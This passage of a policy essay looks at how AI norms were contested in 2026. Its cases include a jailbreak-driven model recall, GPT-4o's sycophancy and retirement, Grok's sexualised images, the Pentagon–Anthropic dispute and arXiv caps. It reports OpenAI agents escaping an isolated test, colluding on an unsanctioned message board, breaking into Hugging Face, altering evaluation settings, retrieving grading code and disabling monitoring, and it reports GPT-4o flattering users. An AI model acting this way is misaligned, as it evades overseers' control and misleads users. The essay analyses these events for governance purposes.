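The most lasting problem is the number of harmless requests that Fable now blocks. Anthropic admits that the new classifier interferes more often with routine coding and debugging. Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because attackers make up a tiny share of users. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 2% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 990 attacks and 19,980 harmless requests, or about twenty harmless requests for every attack. If a wider safety margin raised the 2% to 4%, the ratio would double to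 about forty.

Recall can still be a good tool despite these drawbacks. If the bypass had given the public everything Mythos can do, three weeks without the model would have been a modest precaution. But because of the drawbacks, a government should be able to say what danger it expects a recall to avoid, and should try a smaller measure first if there is time.

### Notice, evidence and appeal

American car-safety law offers a model for a fair recall. When the regulator initially finds that a car has a safety defect, it has to tell the manufacturer what information it relied on. The manufacturer can then respond before the regulator makes a final decision and orders a recall. This process can take many months, which is too slow for a jailbreak that is spreading online. In the worst cases, an AI regulator would need to act first and hold a hearing immediately afterwards.

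CNAS suggests matching the response to the risk. Responses range from patching a jailbreak, to broader corrections and identity checks, to ending public access. The next table adds illustrative deadlines.

| Severity | Response | Notice | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The developer fixes it | An ordinary report | The developer publishes yearly totals |
| Medium | The developer fixes it by a deadline | One week | Outside testers check the fix |
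| High | Only users with verified identities keep access | One day | A hearing within a week |
| Critical | The provider suspends the model for everyone | None beforehand, but written reasons within a day | A hearing within three days; the order lapses after 14 days unless a judge renews it |

Even on the less favourable reading of the Fable case, these rules would have set a deadline for a fix and left the model running. A suspension based on a mistaken first rating could have continued only if it was upheld at a hearing on 15 June.

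The evidence should let an independent tester reproduce the jailbreak, compare the results with other models and try the technique on harder tasks. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA do this through a standing process that receives every report, tests it across the industry and decides when to make it public. Since CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order, someone else should hear the appeal. A court could hear it if the judge had expert help and permission to see classified material. Customers should also have the right to hear from the provider at once what has stopped working, what they can use instead and when to expect more news.

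People who find jailbreaks also need a way to appeal, because companies can underrate a problem as easily as officials can exaggerate one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers grade reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and look better if they find little wrong. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, but participants have to sign agreements that can keep them silent even after the company has fixed the problem.

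Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count the case in published statistics. Eventually they want a clearing house, similar to the CERT centre for software flaws, that grades reports and warns every affected company at once. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could gain work from such a system, but the proposal also addresses a real problem from June, when Amazon's report reached officials who had no standard for assessing it. A clearing house could have sent them a tested severity rating with the warning.

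After the recall, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other developers about the same technique, and may publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the channel but note that the company has no comparable one for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. They think outside pressure explains the difference better than the level of danger does.

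### Two changes to GPT-4o

Most changes to a model in use involve no government. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users quickly noticed that it had begun flattering them. It praised poor business ideas and, in one widely shared example, congratulated someone on stopping their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

OpenAI later explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A company that judges a model by its users' immediate reactions can miss a fault because people enjoy it.

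When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built their work around the older model, and others had come to treat it as a friend. They protested so strongly that Sam Altman promised within about a day to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that was probably several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, and this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

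In April OpenAI withdrew a version that people had used for three days and restored an earlier one. In August it withdrew a model that had been available for fifteen months and replaced it with one that had a noticeably different manner. A change is easiest to reverse soon after it is made, while the old version still exists and few people depend on the new one. It therefore makes sense for a company to release big changes to a small group first and to keep the previous version ready.

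The protests showed how attached people were to GPT-4o, but not that it was good for them. By the time OpenAI retired it, several families had sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged suicides or delusions. If a model harms some of the people most attached to it, asking users whether to keep it will give a misleading answer. Withdrawing it abruptly could hurt the same people, so they need notice and perhaps support, even when retiring the model is right.

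How much notice a company should give depends on why it is making the change. A company that has just broken its own product should fix it at once. One that is retiring an old model to save money or simplify its service can wait months, and OpenAI's two weeks' notice seems short for people who had relied on GPT-4o since 2024. Business customers were less affected in August 2025, because OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API.

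### When nobody can recall the model

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, Lutnick's order could have shut down the company's own service but not the copies on other people's computers. Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested a range of models with 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model and less than 1% for the best two. Scale AI, which produced the study, sells testing services.

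A website that hosts models can delist one, or stop offering it for download. Hugging Face did this in June 2022 to GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on a notoriously racist message board. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, but delisting still made it harder for casual visitors to find and withdrew the site's implied approval.

Removing a popular model from a hosting site can disrupt software that depends on it while leaving the model still available elsewhere, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found images of child sexual abuse in the model's training data and recommended that people stop distributing versions without added safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face the following August without giving a reason. Programs that automatically downloaded the model from that address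 stopped working, but other users soon uploaded replacements.

Users also re-upload removed models to other sites. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hosts could prevent some re-uploads by sharing a list of digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from each removed file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a different code, so reviewers would still have to look for altered versions.

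Rules for cloud companies work best for models as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, because few people can run them on their own computers. A regulator could require companies that offer the model as a service to filter requests, keep records and close the accounts of people who abuse it. This would restore some of the control Moonshot gave up by publishing the weights.

Someone who rents bare servers and installs the model themselves is harder to control. The cloud company may see only that a customer is using a lot of computing power, and inspecting the customer's files would expose private data. Identity checks would at least help the police trace an attacker afterwards. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training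 one, so a rule with the same reporting threshold would not cover it.

Governments can also limit where people use a model. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices because of security concerns. A bank regulator or health ministry could impose a similar order within days of a new finding. Such orders protect the organisations that obey them but have no effect on attackers.

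For people who intend harm, the law has to target either their actions or tools made only to cause harm. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including those generated by any AI model, within 48 hours of a valid request. In February 2025, Britain's government announced that it would criminalise possessing AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison. Such an offence suits a version of a model adapted solely for a criminal purpose, but not a general model like K3, which most people download for legitimate work.

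## Settling disputes over a norm

Regulators argued for most of 2026 about how much the maker of a general chatbot must do to stop users from making sexual images of children. A ban on tools built solely to make such images does not settle that question. Other disputes that year concerned military uses of AI, agents that escaped from a test, and credit for mathematical discoveries.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

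Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, can use Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company, xAI. In late 2025 and early 2026, they could tell Grok to undress a real person in a photo. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes altered pictures of children in sexualised poses, some of which also showed physical harm.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued. It calculated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated both figures from a sample, so Vergnolle's "at least" 23,000 is too definite. But even a tenth of that number would be more than 200 images of children a day.

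Hardly anyone defended the images of children, and people mostly argued about who should have prevented them. Musk said in January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users. Critics blamed xAI for leaving out standard industry protections. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

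Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Within days X announced measures to stop users from editing pictures into explicit images. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. The measures did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images after users said the people shown had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit content still on the service.

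On 3 February Ofcom said its investigation did not include xAI, because the Online Safety Act restricts what the regulator can do about images that a standalone chatbot creates, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom could examine only whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on the social network. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulators' decisions, lists a plan for Ofcom's researchers to test X and Grok from their own accounts in February and March.

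In October, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator had not issued even a provisional finding after nine months. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block the site in Britain.

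Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament and one of the people shown in the images, took a more direct route in July by asking the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Her case tests whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces, which Ofcom's investigation cannot do.

In the European Union, a new law took effect before regulators had penalised anyone over Grok under existing laws. The European Commission had proposed a bill in late 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Members of the European Parliament wanted to add a ban on "nudifier" systems, exempting those with effective safety measures, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced a political agreement on 7 May, less than four months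 after Ofcom opened its case. The ban has applied since 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

The introductory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that an AI provider may not supply a system intended to make intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Nor may it supply a general system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art, demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that need no significant technical modification. A company would therefore have to guard against a jailbreak that anyone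 can type, but probably not against an expert who retrains a downloaded model.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service. None of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and X rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The Commission was still investigating in early December.

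Her complaint about enforcement is fair, and the new ban may have the same problem. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still online on the day the ban took effect. But the British case shows why a new rule was useful. A law about social networks mainly covers how an image spreads, while the EU's ban covers whoever supplies the system that makes it.

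### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

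In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his staff to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

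The Pentagon's main argument was that it should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). Its position can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters choose the people who make the laws and command the armed forces, and those people, rather than an unelected company, should decide what soldiers may do.

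Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data into a detailed picture of someone's life. If he is right about the law, a promise to obey it does little to protect people from that kind of surveillance.

Software companies often restrict what customers may do with their products, and a customer who dislikes the terms can usually buy from someone else. The Pentagon went further by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

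The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering its options, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

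The appeals court ruled seven months after Hegseth's ultimatum, on a fairly narrow question. It held that the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The court did not decide whether autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are acceptable, and Anthropic could keep its two limits if it was willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

Anthropic was large enough to bear losing the contract, though a smaller supplier might have given in. But its refusal alone could not keep AI out of autonomous weapons or surveillance. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within two days. An act of Congress restricting these uses would do much more, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

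### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to the Associated Press (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

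METR's subsequent study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents had used other agents' work to run commands on its research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

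Most rules on AI and hacking are designed for situations where a criminal asks a model for help. In this case no user had asked for an attack, and OpenAI had not released the agents to the public for this work, so refusals and account bans would not have helped. California also judged that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

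On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, arguing that its practices were a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably endangers or obstructs the public. He also alleges that the company's promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

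California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, NPR, 2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes Bonta's accusation that OpenAI built agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. To decide the case, the court may have to determine what safeguards would have been adequate.

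The court could compare OpenAI's precautions with those of other companies, with OpenAI's own promises, or with what experts thought was feasible at the time. If the state won, the court might, for example, order OpenAI to keep test computers disconnected from the internet and to prevent agents from altering the systems that monitor them. The second requirement would address a weakness OpenAI reported in October, when it said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

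OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. That argument could help its defence, because it is harder to call a company careless if its competitors do no better. But if the whole industry knew that agents might misbehave, OpenAI had more reason to isolate its own agents. The court would need to know how well other companies contained their agents in similar tests, and little of that information is public.

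Bonta cites OpenAI's October report as evidence against the company, so other companies may publish less about their failures. A judge could limit this effect by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for milder penalties. California could also lower its reporting threshold, so that staying silent would be riskier for a company than reporting.

The state took just under four months to sue, but the case could last much longer. Local governments in California began a public nuisance case over lead paint in 2000, and the manufacturers settled it for $305 million in 2019. A settlement with OpenAI might come sooner, but it would bind only OpenAI. Other companies and regulators could copy the terms if the parties published them.

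### Mathematicians and the AI companies

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accused AI companies of harming their subject. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

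The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They object that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians value solutions mostly for the understanding that comes with them. A mathematician who solves a hard problem usually finds new methods, which colleagues then discuss and simplify until students can learn them. The medallists say companies often rush to announce results, leaving no time to write them up properly, pick out the new ideas or credit earlier work.

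*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within about a week. One response is from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, for example when they accepted computer-assisted proofs, and that people can interpret an AI's proof after it appears. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about understanding, but it does not address the complaints about haste and missing credit.

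Tao regretted that the medallists had not consulted more widely. They drafted the letter in about a week because they considered the matter urgent. Some prominent mathematicians did not sign it, including the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026).

Mathematicians had consulted more widely over the earlier Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans and which thousands of them have signed. *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) quotes the social scientist Park Han-woo, who sees the declaration as a warning against letting AI's answers replace human judgement and responsibility. He thinks the medallists added a warning against letting speed and the mass production of answers replace understanding.

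Companies have not adopted the Leiden rule on credit. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and that Anthropic lists Claude as an author. OpenAI also did not slow down after the medallists' declaration. Less than four weeks later, on 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch, it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. In November five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, but said the company had not properly credited the human work behind it.

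Researchers have changed their practices more than the companies have. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed that AI had contributed, according to Quanta. This suggests disclosure is becoming normal, though the figure does not show how many authors used AI without disclosing it or whether the declarations influenced the rest.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, could impose a limit rather than only appeal to researchers. From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, in all subjects. It called the cap a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose by about 4% in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education.

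A cap on each person's papers may stop a few people from flooding the moderators, but it does not limit how many people submit. One month is too short to judge it. The cap does little to constrain a large company, which can post 722 manuscripts on its own website in a day, while one person submitting two papers a month would need thirty years to post that many.

### What made the difference

The next table compares the disputes as they stood in early December 2026.

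| Dispute | Visible victims | Existing law | Cost of compliance | Power to enforce | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | Many women and children | Clear about child abuse images, less clear about the chatbot that made them | Fairly low, since other companies already had similar safeguards | Large fines; a court can block X in Britain | A new EU ban within eleven months, but no finding from Ofcom or the Commission |
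| Pentagon and Anthropic | None identified | Gives the Pentagon wide power over its suppliers | Anthropic had to give up two limits or lose the contract | Very strong, since the Pentagon controls its own systems | Exclusion upheld after seven months |
| Hugging Face break-in | One company | General law on nuisance and deception | Probably high, because stricter isolation and monitoring slow research | A court order, if the state wins | A lawsuit after four months, but no ruling |
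| AI in mathematics | Researchers whose work goes uncredited | None on the main complaint | Low for giving credit, higher for delaying announcements | Strong over papers on arXiv, weak over companies | A submission cap and wide disclosure, but little change by companies |

The power to enforce a norm is the explanation that best fits the outcomes of these disputes. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its own systems, and it got most of what it wanted within months. The mathematicians had thousands of signatures but no way to delay a company's announcement, and OpenAI changed little about what it did.

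Visible victims seem to have helped legislators agree on a rule. Anyone could understand what Grok had done to the people in the photos, and the remedy was clear and not very expensive. A bill to amend the AI Act was also already going through the European Parliament, and without it a ban would probably have taken much longer.

Existing law sped up disputes less than one might expect. Sexual images of children were already illegal in Britain and across the EU, but regulators still had to show which company had broken which duty. Public nuisance law is old and flexible, so California could sue without waiting for a new statute, but that flexibility also leaves a judge to work out what OpenAI should have done.

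The cases therefore suggest that visible victims and a cheap remedy make it easier to agree on a rule, while behaviour changes mainly when somebody has the power to enforce it. They can't prove this, because the four factors, each treated as present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and four cases can cover at most four of those. The disputes also differ in country, company and subject, and most are unfinished. All of them became public fights, so they leave out any disagreements that people settled quietly or gave up on.

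Other disputes complicate the pattern. The US government got Claude Fable 5 withdrawn within hours, although nobody had identified a victim. This fits the part about power but shows that quick action doesn't require an identified victim. A better test would be to list every dispute over an AI norm in a given period, including the forgotten ones, and have researchers rate each one on the four factors before looking at its outcome.

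### Settled and imposed norms

A norm is settled when most of the people it restricts accept it and would keep it without a threat. If they follow it only because someone stronger makes them, it is merely imposed. Finnemore and Sikkink's point about justifications helps distinguish the two. A company that calls its breach an accident accepts that it should have behaved differently, while one that denies anyone's right to make the rule does not.

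By this test, the norm against sexual images of children was settled long before Grok. The newer norm, that an AI provider must build in safeguards against them, is partly imposed. Many companies had such safeguards without the EU's ban, but xAI strengthened its own only after a public outcry and while regulators were investigating. If xAI kept them in countries with no such law, that would be good evidence it had accepted the norm.

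Both sides of California's lawsuit accept that a company should contain its agents, since OpenAI did not claim that its agents were entitled to break into Hugging Face. They disagree about how much containment is enough. A court could impose an answer on OpenAI, and that answer would start to look settled if other companies adopted it without waiting to be sued.

Of these norms in mathematics, disclosing AI's help may be the closest to being settled without a penalty. Authors' reasons matter here too, since some may disclose only because a journal requires it. The rule that only humans deserve credit is popular among mathematicians, but they have not settled it with the companies that now produce many of the proofs.

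The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term is the clearest example of an imposed norm. Anthropic still rejects it, one of the three appeals judges dissented, and another court found part of the government's action unlawful. The term also depends heavily on who runs the department, since Hegseth introduced it by directive and a successor could withdraw it the same way.
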